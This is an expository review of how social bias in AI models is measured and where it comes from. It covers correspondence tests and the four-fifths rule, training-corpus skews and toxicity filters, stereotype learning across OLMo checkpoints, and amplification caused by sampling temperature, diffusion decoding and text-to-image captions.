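A correspondence test compares a model's decisions across groups. If a model shortlists 30 of 100 applications with one group's names and 21 of 100 identical applications with another's, the selection gap is 9 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, so this model would fail. Such calculations matter to employers who have to commission audits. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

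The gap between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can give different impressions. Rates of 90% and 81% are 9 points apart, but their ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Rates of 3% and 2% are only one point apart, but their ratio is 0.67, well below the rule's 0.80 threshold. The ratio is more informative when places are scarce, since a rejected applicant cares about the relative odds, but it becomes very noisy when few people succeed.

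A gap can also arise by chance, especially in a small sample. If the 200 applications came from 200 unrelated people, the margin of error on the 9-point gap would be about 12 points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Matching the résumés can make a real difference much easier to detect. Suppose the auditor sends 100 résumés twice, once under each name, and the model shortlists 18 under both names, 12 only under the first and 3 only under the second. The totals are still 30 and 21, but if the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

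The four-fifths rule is meant for real pools of applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. A selection-rate ratio of 0.70 in such a pool might reflect those differences, but in a correspondence test it can't, because the résumés are the same apart from the names. A model that ignores names would pass every correspondence test, but it could still select few women from a real pool because it penalises career breaks.

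Names are also an imperfect signal of group membership. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, notes that a name can convey ancestry, class and other cultural cues together, so when a model treats two names differently, race isn't necessarily the reason. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the result can depend on which cue the auditor uses. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's design can affect the results as much as the demographic bias it is meant to measure, and in a test by Vladimirova and colleagues, changing the prompt alone reversed the conclusion.

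### Refusals

A model may also decline to answer. Vladimirova and colleagues complain that many audits drop refusals as missing data, although Khorramrouz and Levy found in 2025 that refusal rates differ by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Dropping refusals can change the result. Suppose a model assesses all 100 applications from one group and shortlists 30. From another group of 100, it refuses to assess 30 and shortlists 21 of the other 70. Among the applications it assessed, both groups have a selection rate of 30%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the refusals count as applicants who were not selected, the ratio is 0.70.

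Counting refusals as rejections isn't always right, because an application the model refuses to assess might go to a human recruiter. Declining to choose may also be the best answer when two candidates are equally qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats abstention as a separate outcome and reports it apart from the selection rates when models must choose. How much the treatment of refusals matters depends on the model and the task. When Vladimirova and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on workplace writing about Christian and Muslim men and women, no group's refusal rate exceeded 0.125%.

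### Splitting a gap by its causes

Unlike these measures, the method in Plečko's study comparing invented people with respondents to US surveys offers a way to find out how a gap arises. It starts from a causal diagram with four parts: the group ($X$), an outcome ($Y$), facts that the group may influence and that affect the outcome ($W$), and background facts that are merely correlated with group membership ($Z$). For race and diabetes, $W$ includes education, income, body mass index and exercise, while $Z$ is age and sex.

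A difference between groups can arise through three paths. The direct path produces any difference that remains between people from different groups who are alike in $W$ and $Z$. The indirect path runs through $W$, for instance when lower income leads to worse health. The spurious path comes from $Z$, for instance when one group happens to be younger.

To separate them, the method mixes the groups' characteristics. Let $\mu(a,b,c)$ be the average outcome for imaginary people whose risk follows the pattern of group $a$, whose education and income follow group $b$, and whose ages and sexes follow group $c$:

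$$\mu(a,b,c)=\sum_{z,w}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,z,w]\;P(w\mid b,z)\;P(z\mid c).$$

Writing 0 for White people and 1 for Black or Hispanic people, the whole gap is

$$\mu(1,1,1)-\mu(0,0,0)=\underbrace{\mu(1,0,0)-\mu(0,0,0)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mu(1,1,0)-\mu(1,0,0)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{\mu(1,1,1)-\mu(1,1,0)}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

In the diabetes survey, the direct path adds 5.7 percentage points to the risk for Black and Hispanic people, and the indirect path adds 2.7. The spurious path subtracts 5.2 because these groups are younger on average. The total is about 3 points, so a simple comparison of rates would hide most of the disadvantage.

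Plečko then replaces real data with the model's output one step at a time. First the model receives a real person's details and supplies only the outcome. Next it also supplies education, income and similar facts, and finally it invents the whole person. Llama 3.3 70B extracts the facts from the stories, and Plečko had a person check 140 of its extractions. The story was too vague to judge in 4.9% of cases, and the person agreed with Llama's extraction in 96.4% of the rest.

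The table shows three of the effects in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. A positive number means the path makes the outcome more common among Black and Hispanic people.

| Model, outcome and path | Survey | Model supplies outcome | Model supplies $W$ and outcome | Model supplies everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, marijuana, direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
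| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes, indirect | +2.7 ± 1.3 | +3.2 ± 1.3 | −0.1 ± 1.8 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, diabetes, spurious | −5.2 ± 1.3 | −1.8 ± 1.3 | −4.8 ± 2.4 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |

Gemma's reversal on marijuana appears only at the stage where it generates education and income for people of real ages, sexes and races. When it generates everything, the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with the survey. Qwen's reversal on diabetes is firmer. Its direct effect also drops from 5.7 points to about zero once the model supplies the outcome, and ends at −1.8 ± 1.6. If a model doesn't link race to disease, a clinic using it to decide whom to screen could miss patients at high risk, though someone worried about stereotypes might welcome such a model.

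In the third survey, women were 10.4 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000 a year, after allowing for age, race, region, education, hours and type of employer. Across the three surveys, Qwen 3.5 27B reversed more of the real disadvantages than any other model (44%), while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B reversed only 7%. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers.

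I would treat those percentages with some caution. They depend only on the sign and size of each effect, so a tiny real effect that changes sign by chance can count as a reversal. In the income survey, for example, the real indirect effect is 0.3 ± 1.3 points. The method also relies on a person to draw the causal diagram, and anything missing from the diagram may end up in the "direct" effect. The study covers only stories about people written by models with downloadable weights, and the same models may behave differently when making decisions about people.

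### Whether benchmark scores predict behaviour

Sentence-pair tests take much less work to run than audits of real tasks, so they would be useful substitutes if they predicted the audit results. Researchers first examined this question with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A common test checks whether, for example, male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made embeddings more or less biased by this test, then built them into systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test results correlated fairly well with the finished system's bias in a handful of set-ups, but most showed no correlation or a negative one.

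One problem was that the tests and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task, applied it to a different dataset, and found almost no correlation ($r^2$ = 0.025). So a test may predict bias in a task when it closely resembles that task, but then it saves the auditor much less work.

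Results for full language models were no better. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many of the internal measures were incompatible with one another and didn't correlate with unfair allocation of resources. Cao and colleagues compared StereoSet scores with stereotyping in text that the models generated and found no statistically significant correlation for gender (−0.32), race (−0.18) or religion (0.10). Matching the racial groups in the two tests raised the correlation for race only to 0.08.

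Lum and colleagues tested whether benchmarks help in choosing between models. They ran three artificial tests of gender and occupation, then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every artificial test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from a model picked at random. Comparing three models is a crude test, but four Google models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write skewed language exercises.

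Desai and colleagues collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same kind of bias should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings were often only weakly correlated and sometimes negatively correlated. Scores for race and gender on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender on two different benchmarks, which suggests that the format of a test matters more than the group it covers.

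Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This is plausible because, when a text doesn't say who is strong, a model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it failed to notice that the information is missing. The finding matters in practice because developers who release a new model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues add that bias may have many dimensions, in which case weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made.

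Abdullah X ran the most direct recent test, using Chilean surnames that signal high social status. Eight models estimated what kinds of school and university people with various surnames had attended, then scored matched applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Seven of the models assigned significantly more probability to high-status schools for elite surnames than for common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. But elite surnames gave applicants no consistent advantage in the decisions, and for five models any effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the surname-school association and favouritism in the decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

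With only eight models, that estimate is very imprecise. The models also showed hardly any favouritism for the associations to predict, so a stronger link could still exist in tasks where names do affect the outcome. Even so, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association of the eight but treated elite and common surnames almost the same, so an auditor who looked only at its associations would have misjudged its decisions.

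## The view that training data are the main cause

PULSE is a program from Duke University that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. In June 2020, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a White man. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a White man and gave White features to Asian women. Synced (2020) recounts that a professor at Penn State University wrote that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." According to The Gradient, he added that the network had learned from mainly White faces, and that the same system would make everyone look African if someone trained it on pictures from Senegal.

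The way PULSE works makes this plausible. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the program uses an image generator called StyleGAN to create a new face that would look like the input if pixelated, rather than recovering the original face. Many different faces would match the input, so the details missing from it depend on what StyleGAN learned from its training photographs.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that a focus on data alone downplays systemic bias in the machine learning community. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an account of the quarrel, adds that PULSE's developers also blamed racially imbalanced data. When they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. LeCun's wording does not fully explain the error, because a collection of mainly White faces still contains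 other faces, and a system that makes everyone look White exaggerates the imbalance in its data. The make-up of the collection explains the direction of the error better than it explains the error's size.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models*, responded to the dispute by training one model on several collections of faces. The model separated each picture into a label for the collection it came from and a code for everything else, so it could redraw a picture with the same code and a different label. When they changed the label from the collection PULSE had used to a collection of celebrities, the people gained make-up and lost wrinkles, and their ages, hair and skin became less varied. The model was the same throughout, so the change must come mainly from the data. Esser and colleagues still warn that datasets are not the only cause of bias in such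 systems. Their own training method, for example, can pull faces towards an average, which people may find more attractive.

Some researchers hold this view today. Yahia and colleagues concluded from their study of language models that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training". If they are right, a model's biases should already be present in its training data, and training on sufficiently different data should produce different biases.

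### Whose text the corpora contain

Deviation is the easier half of the claim to check, because it mostly requires counting. The largest recent count covers FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections that together hold 30.9 billion web documents. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to link each document to a country, for example by endings such as ".uk". They found 1.33 billion English documents associated with Britain and 546 Chichewa documents associated with Malawi, a ratio of more than two million to one. Even between whole regions of the world, the amount of text differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

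These figures are rough. Only 25.6% of the documents received a country label, because an address ending in ".com" often doesn't indicate a country. This is probably why Britain comes out ahead of the United States. Among the labels that Al Ghussin and colleagues rated most reliable, only 41% matched the country declared on the page. Such errors could easily change the order of two countries with similar figures, but they are very unlikely to account for a ratio of two million.

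The count can also make a small language look better served than it is. Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed 5,954 combinations of language and country, each with at least 500 usable documents. In 34% of these combinations, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 of them, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations. Such a corpus may contain many words in a language but almost no text written by its speakers.

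Few places are missing altogether. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the text by region and by 14 cultural topics, and each of the 266 combinations had at least 50 documents, though that is very few in a collection of 30.9 billion. An earlier version of their analysis found no coverage of several topics in the Caribbean, but it used a sample with about one-fiftieth of the English text. The gaps disappeared when they counted everything. Auditing only a sample can therefore make a rare group appear absent.

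Other corpora are narrower. Less than 2% of Dolma, the open corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo models, is in languages other than English. Differences within English matter too. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, a 2026 study, finds the same advantage for American English in the data, in how models represent words, and in the text they generate.

Thaler and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. But research cited by Hellström and colleagues found that Wikipedia covers a higher proportion of notable women than of notable men. The low share of women is therefore probably due more to unequal chances to become notable than to editors overlooking women. If so, most of the imbalance is bias, and a more complete Wikipedia would not correct it.

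### What filters remove

Before training, developers filter out text they consider toxic or low-quality. If a filter discards more text about one group than about others, it creates a deviation that the web did not have.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four toxicity filters on about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two are trained classifiers. The makers of the widely used C4 corpus applied the list of sexual terms. This list ignores context, so a sentence in a sex education leaflet can fail the filter for the same reason as pornography.

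This list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%. The list also flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of them. The slur list flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Most of the disparity therefore comes from one crude list, which a developer could replace.

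These rates cover only sentences that had already triggered at least one of the four filters. They show which filters caught those sentences, but not how often ordinary sentences about transgender people or women trigger any filter, so they don't measure the share of all writing about each group that is removed.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence describing a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems gave conflicting results, so the filters probably do better on typical text. The filters also missed harmful text. None of the four caught 2,948 sentences that one of the study's safety models classified as toxic or demeaning to a group.

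### Worse service where data are scarce

Training itself gives a reason to expect worse results for rare languages and dialects. The penalty that training minimises is an average over the whole corpus, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its share:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of text of kind $g$ and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average penalty on it. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and the penalty is 4 on the dialect and 2 on everything else. The total is 2.002. Halving the penalty on the dialect would lower the total to 2.000, and so would an improvement of just 0.1% on everything else. A model with limited capacity can therefore reach a very good total while handling the dialect badly.

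African American English is the best-studied case. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that language models correct the dialect without being asked, which is worse service for someone who wants help with a song lyric or a message to a cousin. The study uses sentences that speakers of the dialect wrote for their own purposes. Many earlier datasets were made by converting standard English with rules or a language model, which may not produce anything a speaker would say. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also reports dialect biases throughout the language modelling pipeline.

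Some of the evidence about dialect seems to reflect data bias rather than scarcity. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reviews audits in which models associated tweets in African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime. Too few examples would make a model inaccurate or unsure about a dialect, but would not explain why it connects the dialect with crime. The models seem to have learned that connection from what other people write about the speakers. The *Framework* also criticises a dataset behind some of these audits, which pairs tweets with versions in standard English. The people writing the standard versions were told to change vocabulary and formality as well, so a model might be reacting to informal language in general.

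The cause of silent correction is also unclear. It could be a shortage of dialect text in pre-training, or post-training examples in which the better answer was always in standard English. Training the same model with different amounts of dialect text, and changing nothing else, would distinguish between these causes.

### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

To study whether a model's bias comes from its training data, a researcher needs to compare the model's output with the text it learned from, but most developers keep that text secret. Thaler and colleagues could make the comparison because the language model OLMo and its training dataset, Dolma, are both open. They drew up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation.

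Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The occupation most associated with female words was "homemaker", at 84.8%. Construction jobs had an average total variation distance of 0.37 from an even split, which corresponds to about 13% women. The average was 0.32 for computing and mathematics jobs and 0.01 for healthcare support. In most occupations, women also had a lower share in Dolma than in the US workforce. The corpus is therefore both biased and deviant, because it reflects an unequal labour market and also under-represents women relative to it.

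The team then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about each occupation. They used 23 prompts, such as "The highly capable engineer works", with four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, producing just over three million texts. In the base model's texts, women's share of an occupation rose and fell with their share in Dolma, but was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. The shortfall reached 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, while in cleaning jobs women's share was 2.7 points higher than in Dolma. The two post-trained versions wrote about women more often than the corpus did, which counts against the view that pre-training data alone determine the outcome.

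Part of the 8.5 points may come from how the researchers counted. In the corpus, a sentence about an engineer and his wife adds one male and one female word, which pulls the share towards half. But Thaler and colleagues discarded any model output that contained words of both genders. This difference alone could make the model look more skewed than the corpus.

The prompts and sampling settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share ($R^2 < 0.03$). This rules out the objection that the skew is an accident of wording or temperature. It supports the data explanation less than it may seem to, because the 220 occupations differ so much from one another that any other factor would explain only a small part of the total variation.

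### What a correlation with the corpus can show

People wrote nearly all of the corpus before the model existed, so the model can't have influenced that text. A base model has also learned from nothing else. If its output reflects the fact that nurses are more often women than welders are, it must have learned this from the corpus in some form.

But a correlation reflects the occupations' relative positions, not their level. If a model lowered women's share by 8.5 points in every occupation, its correlation with the corpus would be 1, but the corpus would not explain the 8.5 points. The correlation would also be 1 if the model doubled every occupation's distance from an even split. A model can therefore correlate strongly with the corpus and still add a good deal of unfairness of its own.

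It also does not show which text is responsible. Occupations that appear with "he" in Dolma presumably also appear with men's first names, in captions of photographs of men, and with adjectives that people use mostly for men. All of these patterns would correlate with the outputs, so a developer who balanced only the pronouns could leave in place most of the evidence the model learned from.

### When models learn stereotypes

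Yahia and colleagues studied how bias changes during training. They examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and from Pythia, an older open model family. They scored each checkpoint on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where a higher score means the model prefers the stereotype more often.

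The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model, rounded to whole percentages:

| Category | Untrained | 6.8% of pre-training | End of pre-training | End of mid-training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 46 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gender | 57 | 63 | 65 | 62 | 66 |
| Race or colour | 53 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| Religion | 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Social class or occupation | 47 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 71 |
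| Sexual orientation | 28 | 43 | 44 | 48 | 41 |

Nearly all of the overall rise happened in the first 130,000 steps (6.8% of pre-training), and almost two-thirds of it happened in the first 10,000 (about 0.5%). The later stages changed some categories by a few points but did not change the total.

In the first column, the untrained model rates the stereotyped sentence higher in only 21% of the religion pairs, although it has learned nothing about any religion. The likely reason is spelling. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, and an untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it rates whichever sentence has more letters per token higher. Therefore, 50% is not a reliable zero point. The finished model's 44% on religion looks slightly anti-stereotypical, but training raised the score by 23 points, about as much as for social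 class or occupation, which ended at 71%.

Bias rose as the model's language skill improved. Across the pre-training checkpoints, the overall CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. But any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of causation.

A better test looks at individual sentence pairs, such as the one about lazy or diligent people in Italy. For each pair, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the corpus links the group with each description, using pointwise mutual information:

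$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{\big(c_{40}(u,v)+1\big)\,M}{\big(c(u)+1\big)\big(c(v)+1\big)}.$$

Here $u$ is the group word, $v$ is the description, $c(u)$ and $c(v)$ are their counts, $c_{40}(u,v)$ is the number of times $u$ occurs within 40 words of $v$, and $M$ is the number of words in the sample. Subtracting the value for "diligent" from the value for "lazy" shows which adjective is more strongly associated with the group in the corpus. If the two adjectives are equally common and "Italy" occurs near "lazy" twice as often as near "diligent", the difference is 1.

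They then checked whether pairs with a stronger lean in the corpus also got a more stereotyped response from the model, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no relationship at the start of training. From step 2,000, the relationship was consistently positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks, and it held for most types of bias. In OLMo 2 1B, it strengthened rapidly early in training and then stayed fairly stable through post-training.

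This is good evidence that the models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence. Each model's preferences match its own corpus, pair by pair, and the match appears just when the model starts to learn the language. But the evidence doesn't show that co-occurrence is the only source, and it concerns the probabilities models assign to sentences, which have been a poor guide to decisions about people. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, which asks models to answer questions, but the smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently to post-training.

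### Swapping internal states before and after post-training

A model could change internally while its score stayed the same, so Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which identifies the internal states that cause a behaviour. They ran it on base and post-trained versions of three small models (OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B).

The method needs three runs on each pair of sentences. In the clean run, the model reads them normally, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes at each word and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", so that the model can no longer use it properly. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one clean activation. With $\mathrm{LPD}$ as the average difference in log probability between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, the effect of the restored activation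 is

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{restored}}-\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

An NIE of 1 means that restoring the activation recovers all of the lost preference, and 0 means that it recovers none. For gender in the base version of OLMo 2, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted one. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer raised the preference to about 0.21, an NIE of 0.70.

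Yahia and colleagues next inserted the clean activation from the post-trained version into the base version, and vice versa. The inserted activation worked as well as the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the NIE differed by at most 0.024 across all three model families and three types of bias. The strength of the preferences changed more, from a 9% fall to a 14% rise, with no consistent direction for gender or occupation. They conclude that post-training keeps the representations of bias that pre-training created.

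That conclusion is probably right for these models, but the experiment is a less demanding test than it sounds, because post-training had barely altered the parameters. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of parameters point in the same direction, the typical similarity was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo and 0.9999 for Qwen. Swapping activations between models that similar would probably work on almost any subject, so the results don't show that stereotypes are especially resistant to post-training. Small changes in parameters can also still make a large difference to an assistant's answers.

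The corrupted runs also suggest that the benchmark may not measure stereotyping alone. When noise obscured the group word, OLMo 2 kept about 60% of its apparent gender stereotype. The noise may have left some trace of the word, but some of the remaining preference presumably has nothing to do with the group, because a model may find one of the two descriptions more likely in any sentence.

### Different data and different random seeds

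If training data are the main cause, changing them should change the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the mixture of sources and filters used to produce their training text. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. All 25 models leaned towards stereotypes on both tests.

The differences followed no simple pattern. One series mixed two corpora, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, in five proportions. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from 0% to 100%, the StereoSet score went from 61.0% to 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and finally 61.9%. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so some of these changes are surely noise.

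Chance in training matters as well, as the ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed showed. The seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. The table sets the spread between seeds beside the spread between recipes, with standard deviations in percentage points:

| Score | Ten seeds, same data | 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | 1.2 | 1.8 |
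| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| StereoSet, all pairs | 0.8 | 1.1 |

For gender, the recipe mattered about twice as much as the seed. For race, it mattered no more than the seed, and for physical appearance it mattered less. The comparison is imperfect because the Pythia models have only 410 million parameters, and because chance affects scores more in small categories. The 19.4-point range for physical appearance is only 14 of 72 sentence pairs. For gender, 14 of the 320 pairs make a range of 4.4 points.

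These results weaken the claim that developers can control bias by choosing their data more than they weaken the claim that the data cause it. All 25 recipes consist largely of English text from the same web, and a stereotype that is common throughout that text will survive any change in the mixture. The most unusual recipe, however, kept only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline according to a classifier for educational pages, and its CrowS-Pairs score was 52.0%, against 59.2% for the unfiltered corpus. That gap is well outside the margin of error and wider than any gap between seeds. On StereoSet, the same recipe lowered the score by only two points, which is within the margin of error.

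## The view that learning and sampling add unfairness of their own

Women appeared less often in text generated by OLMo's base model than in its training corpus, and PULSE's outputs skewed even more White than the mostly White set of photographs used in training. Both look like amplification, in which a skew in the outputs is larger than the matching skew in the training data. Amplification is the main evidence for a second view, that the way a model learns and the way software draws outputs from it can enlarge unfairness or even create it.

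Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, disputes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Hooker argues that changing a model's design may take fewer resources than comprehensive data collection, because real data are messy and developers can't foresee every feature that will cause bias. Design choices that affect accuracy for under-represented groups include how long training runs and whether developers use differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single training example.

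Others have since taken up the argument. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often unattainable because society is unequal. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, separates who is responsible for bias from where it arises, and finds that some of it arises in algorithm design and model building. The data still matter, because most of the proposed mechanisms depend on a skew in the data.

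### Temperature

Before drawing a token, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the software samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Suppose these are 70% for "he" and 30% for "she". A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so "he" gets 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and "she" gets 16%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so "he" gets 100%.

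When a model gives a verdict, a low temperature can either enlarge a gap or hide it. Suppose a model would shortlist a résumé with 52% probability under one name and 48% under another. At a temperature of 0, it always shortlists the first applicant and never the second. If the probabilities were 90% and 70%, it would shortlist both every time, and an auditor would see no gap.

Lowering the sampling temperature increased measured bias in some tests and reduced it in others. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores social bias in programs written by models. CodeLlama-70b's score rose from 28.5% at a temperature of 1.0 to 65.2% at 0.2, but codechat-bison became less biased as the temperature fell. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had a bias rate of 0.51 at a temperature of 0 and 0.43 at 1.0, while Qwen3-8B hardly changed. In *Dual-Metric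 Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns Nepal, agreement with biased statements instead rose from 0.36 at a temperature of 0 to 0.43 at 1.0.

Lowering the temperature can increase or reduce bias, because it makes the most likely answer even more likely. If training has made the unbiased answer the most likely one, this reduces bias. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably remove a strong preference. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o still favoured the digit 7 at a temperature of 1.5.

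Sampling settings seem to have little effect on averages in stories about people. They explained little of the variation in OLMo's outputs. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B made 78.6% of its protagonists women at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% at a temperature of 0, where it always chose the most likely token. But an average over many prompts can hide a loss of variety. At a temperature of 0, each prompt produces the same story every time, so someone who repeats a prompt never sees a protagonist of a different gender.

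### Text written out of order

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. One such model, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to a manager being female, but 21% of the managers were women in the stories it generated with the default sampling software. Both measurements used the same model and prompts, so the sampling software must account for the difference.

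At each step, the software draws a token for every blank and keeps only the tokens with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" with a probability of 30%, it will probably discard the word and draw again later, when it may draw "he" instead. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which would reduce the less likely pronoun's probability from 40% to 22%. Changing one line of code removes this effect.

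The second effect comes from the order in which the software writes words. It fills in the most certain words first, and in LLaDA these tend to favour a male protagonist before any pronoun appears. For prompts where the model was almost evenly split between men and women, the share of men was 55% when the software wrote one token per step and 80% when it wrote four. Women were the more likely option among the managers, so the first effect would have favoured them, and the reversal presumably comes from the second effect.

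In LLaDA, after the one-line change, amplification weakened roughly in proportion to $1/T$ as the temperature rose, as the temperature formula predicts. But the text became barely readable before the amplification disappeared, so users couldn't remove it just by raising the temperature. The diffusion models in these tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models that write from left to right don't have either effect.

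### Apparent amplification in image generators

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures by Stable Diffusion with the public collection of captioned images it learned from. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". With $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $D$ as the percentage in the training pictures, they measured amplification as

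$$A = |G-50| - |D-50|.$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, so $A$ is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points. Seshadri and colleagues then made the training captions and the prompts more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
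| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions contained gender words, and 10% in pictures whose captions didn't. A prompt for "an engineer" also contains no gender words, and 10% of the engineers the model produced were women.

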